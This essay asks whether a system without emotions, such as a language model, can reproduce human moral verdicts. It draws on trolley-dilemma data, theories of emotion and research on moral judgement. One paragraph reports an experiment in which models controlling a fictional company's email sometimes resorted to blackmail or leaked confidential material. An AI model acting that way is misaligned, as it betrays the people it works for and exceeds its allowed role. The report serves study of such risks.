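# Can a system without emotions reproduce human moral judgement?

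## The question and three meanings of "affect-free"

The trolley problem is a family of imagined cases that philosophers and psychologists use to study moral judgement (a person's verdict that an act is right, wrong, permissible or blameworthy). In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, where his body will stop it but he will die. Both acts trade one life for five, but most people approve of diverting the trolley and most disapprove of pushing the man. One popular explanation is that people feel horror at the push but not at the switch, and that this horror partly shapes their judgement.

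If that is right, a system that feels nothing lacks something that shapes human verdicts. It might approve of both acts, because it feels no horror that would override the sum. Or it might give the human answers anyway, having learned them from people. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the obvious test case. The answer matters to developers who train them on human moral labels, which are verdicts or ratings that people give to described acts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Jiang and colleagues trained a model called Delphi on 1.75 million such judgements, most of them from educated crowd workers in the United States. If labels like these record people's feelings along with their reasons, a model could fit them well on familiar cases and still get an unlabelled case wrong, because it lacks the feelings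 that helped produce the labels.

### What people answer

The cases come from philosophy. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track with five men on it to a track with one. She compared him with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. She assumed that we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, and that most of us would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man. The doctrine of double effect could explain the difference, because it holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to aim at as an end or a means. Foot had once found the arguments for this doctrine conclusive, but came to prefer another account. The driver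 will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would injure one man to aid others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to aid. Neither account refers to feelings. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, discussed the bystander at the switch and the man on the footbridge, the versions that psychologists later adopted.

*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) compared 2,646 first responses to the two cases from visitors to a website. Of those who read about a passenger turning the train, 89% called the act permissible, compared with 11% of those who read about a man shoving another off the bridge. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a large replication project, repeated the comparison with 6,842 people and found 71% and 17%. On a standard measure of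 effect size, the gap was about half as large as in the first study, but still very large.

A third data set complicates the phrase "most disapprove". *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports responses from 70,000 visitors to a popular website about self-driving cars. Averaged across countries, 81% chose to divert the trolley and 51% chose to push the man. The visitors were self-selected (the researchers estimate that a third were young, college-educated men), and they were asked what "the man in blue" should do, which is not quite the same as asking what is permissible. Still, in all 42 countries, more people endorsed diverting the trolley than pushing the man. The ordering of the cases is therefore the solid finding, while the level of approval varies with the sample and the country. An even split on the footbridge case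 does not by itself show that a model is unlike people.

Awad and colleagues suggest that such a widespread ordering reflects basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they give no evidence for this inference. Even if they are right, a basic process could be a feeling or a rule that people apply without noticing and with little feeling.

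The case for feeling rests partly on experiments that vary the physical details of a dilemma. For *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) recruited 27,502 people in 45 countries and compared sacrifices with and without personal force, meaning that the agent kills with his own effort. In the trolley version, personal force lowered the acceptability of the act by 0.6 to 1.1 points on a nine-point scale, depending on the group of countries. The researchers excluded four fifths of their sample under rules set in advance, in many cases because people already knew the problem, but the effect remained when they included those people. They note that others have attributed the effect to emotions such as guilt and shame. Their own experiment varied force and intention but not emotion, so the emotional explanation needs support from other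 evidence.

Researchers call approval of the harmful act in such a case a utilitarian response, after the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. The name describes only the answer, which a person or a machine can give without holding the theory.

### Judging, being moved and acting

Affect is the general term for feelings, moods and emotions. Psychologists often describe an affective state by how pleasant and how activated it is. An emotion is usually an episode directed at something, such as anger at a cheat or fear of a dog. A mood lasts longer and need not be about anything. Psychologists disagree about what makes a state an emotion. The main dispute is whether an evaluation of events produces the emotion or the mind builds it from simpler feelings and concepts.

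Moral judgement is distinct from moral motivation and from conduct. Someone can judge that he ought to visit his sick aunt but feel no motivation to go, or feel motivated and still stay at home. Hauser and colleagues studied what people perceive as right or wrong, and explicitly set aside how people use that knowledge from day to day. The trolley results above therefore concern judgements about hypothetical cases, and do not show what the same people would do in a real one.

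Some philosophers think the separation goes too far. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that morals influence what we do, that reason alone never does, and that morals therefore cannot come from reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism*, this argument depends on internalism, the view that moral judgements are intrinsically motivating. If internalism holds in a strict form, a system without motivation makes no moral judgements, however closely its outputs match ours.

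Even so, we can ask whether the system's sentences match people's. Matching is a weaker achievement, but researchers can measure it, so "reproduce" here means giving the verdicts that people give, across the cases where people's verdicts differ. A system could do that and still behave badly. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave models from several developers control of email in an invented company, then put them under conflicting goals. Although the models scored well on ordinary tests of safety and judgement, in some runs they resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential material, so at least for models, good verdicts are poor evidence of good conduct.

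### Affect-free in body, in experience and in function

Journalists and researchers often say that language models have no emotions. The subtitle of Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* states this as fact. The article discusses moral advice from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two OpenAI models since superseded, and reports that 900 online evaluators rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral and trustworthy than that of the columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. This result does not show that morality is possible without emotion, because giving advice that readers rate highly is a different task from matching people's verdicts, and "no emotions" can mean several things.

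"Affect-free" can mean that the system has no body, and so no racing heart, sweating palms or circulating hormones. Nobody disputes that a typical language model is affect-free in this sense. If emotion influences human verdicts through the body, for example because people take a lurch in the stomach as a sign that an act is wrong, then a model cannot reach verdicts that way, though it may reach the same ones by other means.

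"Affect-free" can also mean that the system has no felt experience, so it does not feel horror as a person does. Most people assume this of language models, but no accepted test can settle it. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that a lack of experience, if real, would matter less than one might think. It claims that a being without sentience could have both of the moral powers that the political philosopher John Rawls identified: a sense of justice and the capacity to form a conception of the good. Part of the argument is that a political idea of the person should not depend on contested theories about which mental states require feeling. That is a good reason to leave such theories out of politics, but a weaker reason to think them false. The paper does not claim that any present AI system clearly has either power.

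Finally, "affect-free" can mean that nothing inside the system plays the role that emotion plays in us. Fear, for example, is at least a state that arises when someone registers a threat and that then changes what they notice, prefer and conclude. A system could have a state with that role without having a body, and without having any experience, or at least without anyone being able to tell whether it had any. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) uses the term functional emotions for internal representations of emotion concepts that shape a language model's behaviour much as emotion shapes ours. It does not infer from them that the model has subjective experience. Because interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, report finding such representations, the paper holds that one cannot dismiss the matter by looking at outputs alone. It also requires that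 an emotional episode belong to an agent and not merely occur in a system.

A language model can therefore be affect-free in body without being affect-free in function. This distinction is the one that matters in the footbridge case. Suppose horror contributes to the human verdict by adding a heavy weight against killing someone with one's own hands. An internal state that nobody feels could add the same weight and produce the same verdict. The lack of experience would have to change the answers only if feeling the horror did something that no unfelt state could do, and it is hard to say what that would be.

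### What sentimentalists and rationalists expect

Sentimentalists hold that morality rests on feeling. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, Hume thought we can tell that an act is wrong only because we have emotional capacities as well as reason. He thought moral evaluation resembles the appreciation of beauty and depends heavily on sympathy, the ability to share what other people feel. Kauppinen (2012), in *Sentimentalism*, describes the general idea as the view that what we admire and detest, and whom we praise and blame, are fundamental to ethics. A sentimentalist should expect a system without feeling, left to itself, to miss distinctions that people draw easily, or to draw them in odd places. But this expectation depends on the version of sentimentalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* separates the claim that feelings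 explain our approval and blame from the claim that moral facts themselves refer to our feelings, as the fact that rotten food is disgusting refers to our disgust. Someone born without a sense of smell can learn which foods disgust other people. Similarly, a system without feeling could learn which acts horrify us if it had people to learn from.

Rationalists hold that the authority of morality comes from reason. Immanuel Kant argued that the moral law binds every rational being, regardless of what it feels. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg developed a related theory in which people pass through stages of moral reasoning. At the last stage, they can justify their decisions by the Kantian principle that one must treat people as ends and never merely as means. On this view, a system without feelings lacks nothing essential. If it reasons well, it should reach sound verdicts and be able to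 state the principle behind them. Those verdicts might still differ from ordinary people's, since Kant was describing what reason requires and ordinary people may fall short of it, so a rationalist could side with a model that disagrees with the majority.

The results of Hauser and colleagues are a problem for Kohlberg. Most of their respondents could not give a justification that explained their own pattern of answers, and the pattern varied little with age, education or religion within their sample. People were evidently not deriving verdicts from principles they could state. But this doesn't show that the sentimentalists are right. The researchers also tested a pair of cases in which the agent throws a switch and nobody touches anyone. The cases differ only in whether the harm to one person is the means of saving five others or a side effect. Fewer people accepted the harm as a means (56%)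 than as a side effect (72%). Hauser and colleagues take this as a sign that people unconsciously represent who caused what, and with what intention, and judge by that, though they allow that emotion may also play a part.

The sizes of the two gaps suggest that it might. Changing only whether the harm was a means or a side effect moved approval by 16 points. The original switch and footbridge cases, which also differ in physical contact and in whether the agent introduces a new threat, are 78 points apart. A system that represented only causes and intentions could plausibly reproduce the smaller gap. Feeling could matter most in the rest of the larger gap, so the contrast between switch and footbridge is a leading candidate for an affect-dependent distinction, which is a difference between two cases that people judge differently at least partly because the cases evoke different feelings.

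### How a language model learns its verdicts

Nobody writes moral rules into a language model line by line. Developers begin with pretraining. They gather an enormous body of text from web pages, books, encyclopaedias and computer code, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens which really came next become more probable. Van Duijn and colleagues give the quantity that this process maximises as

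Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ),

where uᵢ is the token at position i, the k tokens before it are the context, and Θ stands for the parameters. In words: find the parameters under which the text that people actually wrote is as unsurprising as possible. No one has to mark any of this text as right or wrong.

A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions, so developers fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example requests with suitable responses. Then they train it on preferences. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare the model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and they adjust the language model until the second model predicts high ratings for its answers. Some developers train on the preferences directly, without the second model, and many now use a stronger AI system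 to supply part of the ratings, which makes the human raters' influence less direct.

Human feeling can enter at both stages. People who write about these cases tend to describe shoving a man off a bridge as murder, but are more likely to call the diverted trolley a tragedy. To predict their words well, a model has to learn which cases draw condemnation and which draw regret. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) proposes that models may absorb statistical links between emotional cues and moral evaluations from such patterns in text, without reasoning about affect. Feeling can also enter through ratings. A rater who winces at an answer is likely to mark it down, and the model learns from that mark whether or not it has a similar reaction.

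This changes what a match between model and human verdicts can prove. Suppose a model approves of the switch and condemns the push. A rationalist may say that it reasoned its way to those verdicts, and a sentimentalist may say that it borrowed the feelings of the people it learned from. The verdicts alone fit both explanations, and they also fit memorisation. Van Duijn and colleagues report that language models' early successes on a famous psychological test for children lost much of their force once critics pointed out that the test and its answers were all over the internet, and that small changes to the story sharply lowered the models' scores. The trolley cases have been in print since 1967, so a model may simply have memorised people's answers to them.

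## Settle what emotion is: appraisal and constructionist theories

To tell whether a language model lacks what horror adds to people's judgement of the footbridge case, we need to know what horror is. Psychologists largely agree on what happens during an emotion. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, gives the example of a hiker who sees a bear. The hiker judges it dangerous, his heart speeds up, he feels something unpleasant, his jaw may drop, he wants to flee, and he attends to nothing else. Psychologists disagree about which of these produces the rest. Appraisal theorists hold that the judgement of danger comes first, while constructionists hold that fear arises when the brain uses a concept to interpret a bodily state.

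### The appraisal checks

Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus, who developed appraisal theory in the 1960s, started from the fact that people react differently to the same event. An exam terrifies one student and bores another. Arnold and Lazarus attributed the difference to appraisal, the evaluation of an event against one's concerns. Lazarus distinguished between appraising what is at stake and appraising what one can do about it. In the 1980s, Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth asked students to recall episodes of fifteen emotions and to rate, among other things, how responsible they and others had been and how certain they had felt about what was happening. Students tended to hold someone else responsible when they recalled anger and themselves responsible when they recalled guilt, and they associated fear with uncertainty.

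Klaus Scherer turned the idea into a sequence of checks, summarised in his reply printed with Lindquist, Wager and colleagues' *The brain basis of emotion* (2012). The checks are whether the event is new, whether it is pleasant or unpleasant in itself, whether it helps or hinders what the person wants, whether she can cope with it, and whether it fits her idea of herself and social norms. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) includes a check on whether the person or someone else caused the event, which matters a great deal for morality. Most of this takes no deliberate thought, because the checks run at every level from sensory reflexes to explicit reasoning. Scherer cites brain-wave recordings in which the responses to novelty, pleasantness and goals came in the order he had predicted.

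The result of each check changes other systems: what the person is inclined to do, her hormones, heart and muscles, and what she feels. The bodily changes then feed back into the appraisal. On Scherer's account, the checks start the emotion and are part of it, but the emotion is the whole episode in which these systems synchronize. The person notices the emotion, and may name it, only if the systems synchronize strongly enough.

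### A broken promise, from both sides

Suppose Ana has promised to drive her friend Ben to a job interview at nine. At half past eight she decides she would rather stay in bed and sends him a message saying she isn't coming. An hour later she thinks about what she has done.

| Check | Ben, reading the message | Ana, an hour later |
|--|--|--|
| Novelty | He expected her car, so the message surprises him | The act is old news, but its effect on Ben strikes her only now |
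| Pleasantness in itself | A text message is neither pleasant nor unpleasant | The bed was warm |
| Goals | He may lose the job | She got her rest but may lose a friend |
| Cause | Ana, by choice | Herself, by choice |
| Coping | He can call a taxi and have it out with her | She can apologise and make amends |
| Norms and self-image | She broke her word to him | She broke her word, and she thinks of herself as reliable |
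| Likely emotion | Anger at Ana | Guilt |

Anger inclines people to confront someone and guilt inclines them to repair the damage, as Goldenberg and Gross note. Changing a single answer changes the emotion. If another driver had wrecked Ana's car overnight, Ben would be disappointed and might be angry with the driver, while Ana would feel sorry but not guilty. At 8.25, before the message, Ben doesn't know whether Ana is coming and can do little about it, so he is afraid of missing the interview. And if Ana doesn't care about Ben or promises, the checks on goals and norms detect no problem, and she goes back to sleep.

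Ben's answers about harm, cause and norms already contain nearly everything a bystander needs to judge that Ana acted wrongly. This fits Hauser and colleagues' suggestion that people unconsciously represent who caused what, and with what intention. That representation could produce both the verdict and the anger, without either depending on the other.

The evidence for appraisal theory has a weakness, because people who are asked why they were angry may describe the anger rather than its cause. Lindquist and colleagues distinguish theories in which appraisals cause the emotional response from theories in which they only describe what the emotion is like. *Justifications of emotional responses to eliciting situations* (2022) found that people's evaluations were a more reliable guide to their moral emotions than the situations they were reacting to, as appraisal theory predicts. But the evaluations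 came from people's own justifications, which may also describe the emotion rather than its cause. The paper also concludes that some situations strongly favor one particular appraisal, and that some events might trigger a reaction without any evaluation.

### Core affect and constructed emotion

Constructionists such as James Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett start their account of emotion with the body. *A two-tier model of abduction* (2025) traces their central insight to an older theory, often credited to William James, that we are afraid because we tremble, rather than the reverse. Constructionists add that trembling alone does not amount to fear.

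Lindquist and colleagues start with core affect, which they define as the mental representation of bodily changes that people sometimes experience as pleasure or displeasure, with some degree of arousal. The brain gets information about these changes through interoception, the sensing of the heart, gut and other internal organs. Core affect varies constantly. It isn't anger or guilt, and it isn't about Ana or anyone else until the brain links it to something.

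People make that link with concepts, drawing on past experience to interpret the state in its setting, usually without effort or awareness. A racing heart can become a physical symptom, a feeling of being wound up, or an episode of anger. A feeling can also seem to be a property of its object, so that a food seems delicious or a person seems nasty. In that case Ben would experience his displeasure as a fact about Ana, perhaps without noticing that he was angry. If this happens often, feelings could shape moral judgements that people take to be plain observations.

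Barrett and Simmons (2015) describe the process as prediction. The brain holds expectations, built from past experience, about what causes its sensations, and incoming signals revise them. Bayes' rule gives the form of the revision:

P(anger | sensation) = P(sensation | anger) × P(anger) / P(sensation)

Suppose Ben's heart is racing, and anger and fear are the only candidates. If a racing heart is equally likely with either, it doesn't change the odds set by the context. Just after Ana's message, the context might make anger four times as likely as fear, which gives anger a probability of 0.8. Five minutes earlier, while Ben was watching the clock, the odds might have been reversed, and the same racing heart would have been fear. The numbers are invented, but they show how, in this theory, one bodily state can be two different emotions. Predictions also act on the body. *Active interoceptive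 inference and the emotional brain* (Seth and Friston, 2016) reviews the idea that the brain's predictions drive the reflexes that regulate bodily states. A brain that expects a quarrel could then raise the pulse before the quarrel starts.

According to *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (2026), people learn emotion concepts from their own past and from others. On this view, they need these concepts because episodes of anger have so little in common. One person shouts, another goes quiet, and a third smiles. Frye and Lindquist hold that concept knowledge groups these varied episodes into a single category, and Lindquist and colleagues think the word "anger" helps hold that category together.

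David Sander, an appraisal theorist who also replied to Lindquist and colleagues, objects that the body must respond to something before anyone can sense the response, so some process must already have registered that Ana's message mattered. Lindquist and colleagues answer that construction can begin with a concept as easily as with a change in the body, and they treat detecting important events as part of what core affect does. Both sides therefore accept that some process evaluates the message early, but only appraisal theorists say this evaluation causes the emotion. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) argues instead that Barrett's emphasis on interoception conflicts with the evidence about theories like James's. It defends Rolls's theory, in which emotions are states that rewards and punishers produce and that give an animal its goals for action.

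### Looking for each emotion in the brain

If fear, anger and disgust are separate biological kinds, one might expect each to have its own place in the brain. The usual candidates were the amygdala for fear, the front of the insula for disgust, the orbitofrontal cortex for anger and the anterior cingulate cortex for sadness. Lindquist and colleagues pooled brain-imaging studies published between 1990 and 2007 in which people felt or perceived fear, disgust, anger, sadness or happiness. They looked for regions that were active whenever a given emotion occurred (consistency) and only for that emotion (specificity).

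Every brain region that was active for one emotion was also active for at least one other. The amygdala was more consistently active when people perceived fear than when they perceived other emotions. When people felt emotions themselves, its activity increased consistently for disgust but not for fear. Lindquist and colleagues think the amygdala responds to whatever is new or important, and in 53 of the 57 comparisons involving the perception of fear, participants were looking at startled faces, which are unfamiliar to the typical student volunteer. Regions that support memory, language and attention were also active, as one would expect if the brain builds emotions with concepts.

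Stephan Hamann, who defends the view that some emotions are basic and distinct, replied that his 2010 meta-analysis with Vytal had found the opposite, with brain activity distinguishing every pair of emotions they compared. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because two emotions can differ in the brain even if neither has a region to itself. Vytal and Hamann compared emotions two at a time, whereas Lindquist and colleagues compared each emotion with the average of the others, a procedure that *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* (2017) also describes. A region that separates fear from happiness but not from disgust counts as a difference in the first analysis but may not show up in the second.

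The philosopher Andrea Scarantino replied that distinct emotions don't need brain regions of their own. Broca's area is involved in both language and preparing movements, because a region's function depends on the network it is working in. Fear could therefore have its own network made entirely of shared regions. Lindquist and colleagues had written that such a widely distributed network would be consistent with their theory. Scarantino strongly disagreed, because a network that reliably produced fear would make fear a cause in its own right. More scans won't resolve this until both sides agree on what a network for fear would look like. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (2015) moved the search to distributed patterns. It treats the amygdala and insula as involved in fear and disgust, but neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

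Brain scans also show only which regions are active, not which ones an emotion needs. Intervening in the brain gives better evidence for distinct emotions. Caruana and Gallese, in another reply, report that electrically stimulating the front of a monkey's insula made the animal grimace in disgust and refuse food, while stimulating further back made it smack its lips, a friendly gesture. Lindquist and colleagues accept that particular behaviours have their own circuits but deny that any such behaviour is the emotion itself. A rat in danger may freeze, run away or kick bedding at the threat, and they see no reason to call the circuit for any one of these behaviours the fear circuit.

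The 2012 meta-analysis is strong evidence against the view that each emotion has its own brain region. It is much weaker evidence for constructionism, and Scherer thinks the same results support appraisal theory equally well. Lindquist and colleagues draw a conclusion that bears directly on the trolley cases: if emotion and cognition share most of their machinery, we need not assume that they compete when someone decides whether to sacrifice one person for several. In that case, we also shouldn't think of a system without affect as a human judge with one part removed.

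### Disgust, anger and kinds of offence

Researchers also disagree about whether each kind of moral offence has its own emotion. According to the CAD hypothesis (for contempt, anger and disgust), people feel contempt at breaches of communal duty, anger at harm or unfairness to individuals, and disgust at offences against purity, such as taboo sex. If these links were fixed, a system without disgust should misjudge offences against purity but judge harm well.

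In *A Constructionist Review of Morality and Emotions*, Cameron, Lindquist and Gray (2015) found that moral judgement and emotion are linked, but that harm is not linked exclusively to anger, nor purity to disgust. They suggest that apparent links of this kind may come from general features that the offence and the emotion share, such as unpleasantness. Lindquist also led the 2012 meta-analysis, so the two reviews come from the same school of thought. *How to think about emotion and morality* (2017) develops the 2015 suggestion into an account in which moral judgement combines a broken norm, negative affect and perceived harm, whatever the offence.

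The ratings in *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* fit this view. People judged a story more immoral the more disgusting it was, but also the more angering, saddening or frightening it was. Since half of the forty stories described moral behaviour, a general sense of unpleasantness could have produced all four correlations.

Other studies do find differences between disgust and anger, though these don't always match the distinction between purity and harm. In *Beyond Purity*, participants associated cruelty to an animal with more disgust than domestic abuse, and domestic abuse with more anger. Both acts are harmful, so purity can't explain the difference. The proposed explanation is that people feel disgust at what an act reveals about someone's character, and anger at the act itself and its consequences. Ben might be angry that Ana let him down, and disgusted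 to learn that she enjoys letting people down. The 2022 study of justifications conflicts with part of this explanation, because it found that bad character did not seem to explain disgust at incest or at sources of infection.

Defenders of fixed links also reply that people who call an unfair act disgusting are using the word as a metaphor for anger. Van der Eijk and Columbus, in *Expressions of moral disgust reflect both disgust and anger*, note that there is support both for this account and for the rival view that moral disgust is an emotion in its own right. Metaphor is unlikely to be the full explanation, because laboratory studies have also recorded bodily signs of disgust at offences that have nothing to do with purity. Certain emotions still tend to accompany certain offences, but this tendency is too loose to predict that a system without disgust would fail only on purity offences,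 so a test of such a system should cover many kinds of offence.

### What each theory implies for a machine

Scherer holds that his checks run on the brain's general machinery for perception, association and inference, and a computer can do versions of all of these. If the checks produce the moral judgement, and the racing heart and felt anger only follow, a system that answers the checks as people do should reach people's verdicts without feeling anything. To judge Ana, it would have to work out what her message means for someone who wants a job, but it would not need to want one itself. Ortony and colleagues, whom Nerantzi quotes, had a similar aim when they formalised emotions for computers. They wanted a system that could predict and explain people's emotions, and saw no point in one that had them. Nerantzi also notes that Adolphs and Anderson think a robot could in principle have emotions.

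The footbridge case is harder for such a system than the broken promise. Someone who imagines pushing the man appraises the act against her own concerns, which may include an aversion to killing with her hands that she has never put into words. A system that wasn't given that concern could run every check correctly and still get the wrong answer.

Constructionism instead divides the problem into emotion concepts and core affect. A language model is well placed to acquire the concepts, because it learns from text in which people apply the word "anger" to thousands of dissimilar episodes. But it has no body to regulate, so it appears to have no core affect, and therefore nothing like the bodily signals that Antonio Damasio calls somatic markers. Since its training text already reflects some of other people's feelings, we should expect it to fail to reproduce human moral judgements mainly where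 bodily states alter those judgements in ways the text doesn't record. Goldenberg and Gross use both theories to argue against attributing emotions to current language models.

A body may not be necessary, however. Lindquist and colleagues hold that a person can have core affect without a functioning peripheral nervous system, as long as their brain has representations of bodily states from past experience. *Simulating Emotions* (2019) presents a computational model of how an agent infers its own emotional state and learns emotion concepts. An engineer could presumably build a machine that monitored its own condition and used such concepts to interpret the readings. It is unclear whether the readings would be core affect or only resemble it.

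To find out which theory is right about moral judgement, an experimenter would have to change people's bodily state while their answers to the checks stayed the same. She could give half of her participants, at random, a drug that dampens arousal, and ask everyone how badly Ana's message hurt Ben, who was responsible, whether it broke a norm and how wrong it was. A simple model of the verdict would be

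wrongness = a + b₁ × harm + b₂ × responsibility + b₃ × norm violation + d × arousal.

If the checks fully determine the verdict, d should be zero, and people who answer the checks alike should judge alike with or without the drug. If core affect contributes directly, participants with more arousal should judge Ana more harshly even when their answers to the checks match. The experimenter has to measure the checks because, in Scherer's theory, bodily changes feed back into them, so a change in the verdicts alone would fit either account. *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment* (Gray, MacCormack and colleagues, 2022) separates gut arousal from appraisals of the act, such as a rating of how disgusting it is, as this test requires, and reports a randomised study that tested the account.

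A language model can add to this evidence mainly where its verdicts differ from people's, because agreement has too many possible explanations. Suppose a researcher writes new pairs of cases that people appraise alike but that differ in how much they physically arouse them. If the model appraises the cases as people do, and its verdicts differ from theirs only where the arousal differs, the missing bodily state probably explains the difference. If its wrong verdicts come from mistakes about harm, responsibility or norms, the problem is its appraisal, which its developers could improve without giving it anything like a feeling.

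## Settle what emotion does in a moral judgement

Appraisal theorists and constructionists can agree that most people feel horror at the thought of pushing the man off the footbridge, but this doesn't settle what role the horror plays in the judgement. It may help to produce the verdict, or it may be a reaction to an act the person has already judged wrong. Four accounts of moral judgement differ on this role, so they make different predictions about a judge who feels nothing.

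### Four accounts and their predictions

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gave emotion the leading part in his social intuitionist model of 2001. In this model, someone who hears about an act has a moral intuition, a verdict that comes to mind at once, with a feeling of approval or disapproval but without awareness of the steps behind it. Reasoning usually comes afterwards, to defend the verdict to other people. Haidt pointed to people who keep a verdict after running out of reasons for it. He allowed that people sometimes reason their way to a judgement, but thought this rare. If the model is right, a system without such intuitions would have little to start from and should give few firm verdicts of its own. It could copy other people's verdicts, but it would be doing something different from what people do, because in Haidt's model even a good argument works mainly by triggering a new intuition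 in the listener.

Joshua Greene's dual-process theory gives reasoning a larger role. In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) says that automatic emotional responses drive people to disapprove of killing one person to save several, while controlled cognitive processes drive approval. Researchers call the disapproving answer "deontological", after theories that hold some acts wrong even when they would have the best results. Like "utilitarian", the word describes only the answer. On Greene's theory, a judge without emotion would have only the number of lives to consider, and would be expected to approve of both the switch and the push.

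Fiery Cushman argued in 2013 that the important division is between the value of actions and the value of outcomes. He took it from research on reinforcement learning, in which an animal or a computer program learns from reward and punishment. One simple way to learn the value of an action is to adjust it a little after each result:

Q(shove) ← Q(shove) + α × [r − Q(shove)]

Here Q is the current value of shoving someone, r is the reward or punishment that follows, and α is the speed of learning. Suppose a child starts at zero, every shove earns a scolding worth −10, and α is 0.2. The value falls to −2 after one scolding, −3.6 after two and about −9 after ten. From then on it belongs to shoving as such, whatever a particular shove would achieve. To value an outcome, by contrast, one needs to know what the action would lead to:

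V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The second measure multiplies the probability of each possible outcome o of action a by its worth, then adds up the results. Pushing the man does well on this measure and badly on the first. People haven't been scolded for throwing switches, so that action doesn't do badly on the first measure. Cushman and colleagues reported in 2012 that people who performed harmless imitations of violence, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter, had a stronger bodily stress response than people who only watched. The performers knew that nobody would be hurt, so the action itself must have been aversive.

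This account makes "a judge without emotion" ambiguous. A judge who lacked only the learned aversion to shoving would approve of the push, but one who also didn't care about outcomes would have no reason to save the five. Q is only a number, so a program could have the aversion to shoving without feeling it.

Rationalists put the verdict before the emotion. In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), the philosopher Joshua May argues that moral judgement comes from inference, much of it unconscious, about things like harm and intention. He thinks emotions typically follow these judgements, and influence them mainly by directing attention or supplying information. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* (Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler, 2012) describes a related view, defended by Hauser and others, that a "universal moral grammar" produces the verdict, and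 emotion and conscious reasoning both come after it. On either view, a judge without emotion who understood the cases as people do should give the same answers as people, including the refusal to push.

### The brain-imaging study of 2001

Greene's theory grew out of an attempt to detect emotion while people were making moral judgements. *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene, 2001) reported two experiments, each with nine students who judged 60 dilemmas inside a brain scanner. For each dilemma, they had 46 seconds to read three screens of text and press a button to call the proposed act "appropriate" or "inappropriate".

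Brain scans are too noisy to compare two single cases, so the team needed one set of dilemmas like the footbridge and another like the switch. To sort them, they had to guess what distinguished the footbridge case. They classed a dilemma as personal if the act could be expected to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat. The personal dilemmas included stealing one person's organs to save five people and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The impersonal dilemmas included keeping the money from a lost wallet. A third set had no moral content and asked, for example, whether to travel by bus or train.

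The personal dilemmas produced more activity than the others in three areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion: the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus. They produced less activity in areas linked to working memory. The second experiment reproduced most of these results and measured response times. Participants took longer to call a personal harm appropriate than to call it inappropriate, and the other dilemmas showed no such difference. People who approved of the push apparently had to overcome a feeling first. Greene compared the delay to the one that occurs when people have to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green.

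The causal argument rested mostly on the response times. The delay in answering suggested that emotion was influencing the answer, whereas the scans showed at most that emotion accompanies certain dilemmas, which a rationalist would also expect.

### What weakened the first reading

The delay turned out to be an artefact. McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009), in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, reanalysed the data dilemma by dilemma. The personal set included several cases in which the harm had no compelling justification, and almost everyone rejected these quickly. Suppose, for example, that people take six seconds to answer either "yes" or "no" in dilemmas with a real conflict, but only four to reject pointless killings. If half of all the "no" answers come from the pointless killings, the average "no" takes five seconds and the average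 "yes" six, even though approving takes no longer than rejecting when there is a real conflict. When McGuire and colleagues looked only at dilemmas with a real conflict, the difference disappeared.

Greene accepted this and wrote that the response times did not support his theory, but he replied that other evidence did. In an experiment that he and colleagues published in 2008, a distracting mental task slowed utilitarian answers but not deontological ones. However, a further analysis of that experiment found that the participants who gave utilitarian answers most often gave them faster than their other answers when nothing distracted them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that approval always has to overcome a quicker feeling.

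*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) raises a different objection to the scans. The 2001 study compared kinds of dilemma but did not compare the brains of people who said yes with those of people who said no. It also inferred emotion from activity in brain areas that have several functions. In Greene's own data, the supposedly emotional areas showed no significant response when five of the participants read emotional words in the scanner. The scanner also could not image the orbitofrontal cortex, which some researchers consider important for moral judgement.

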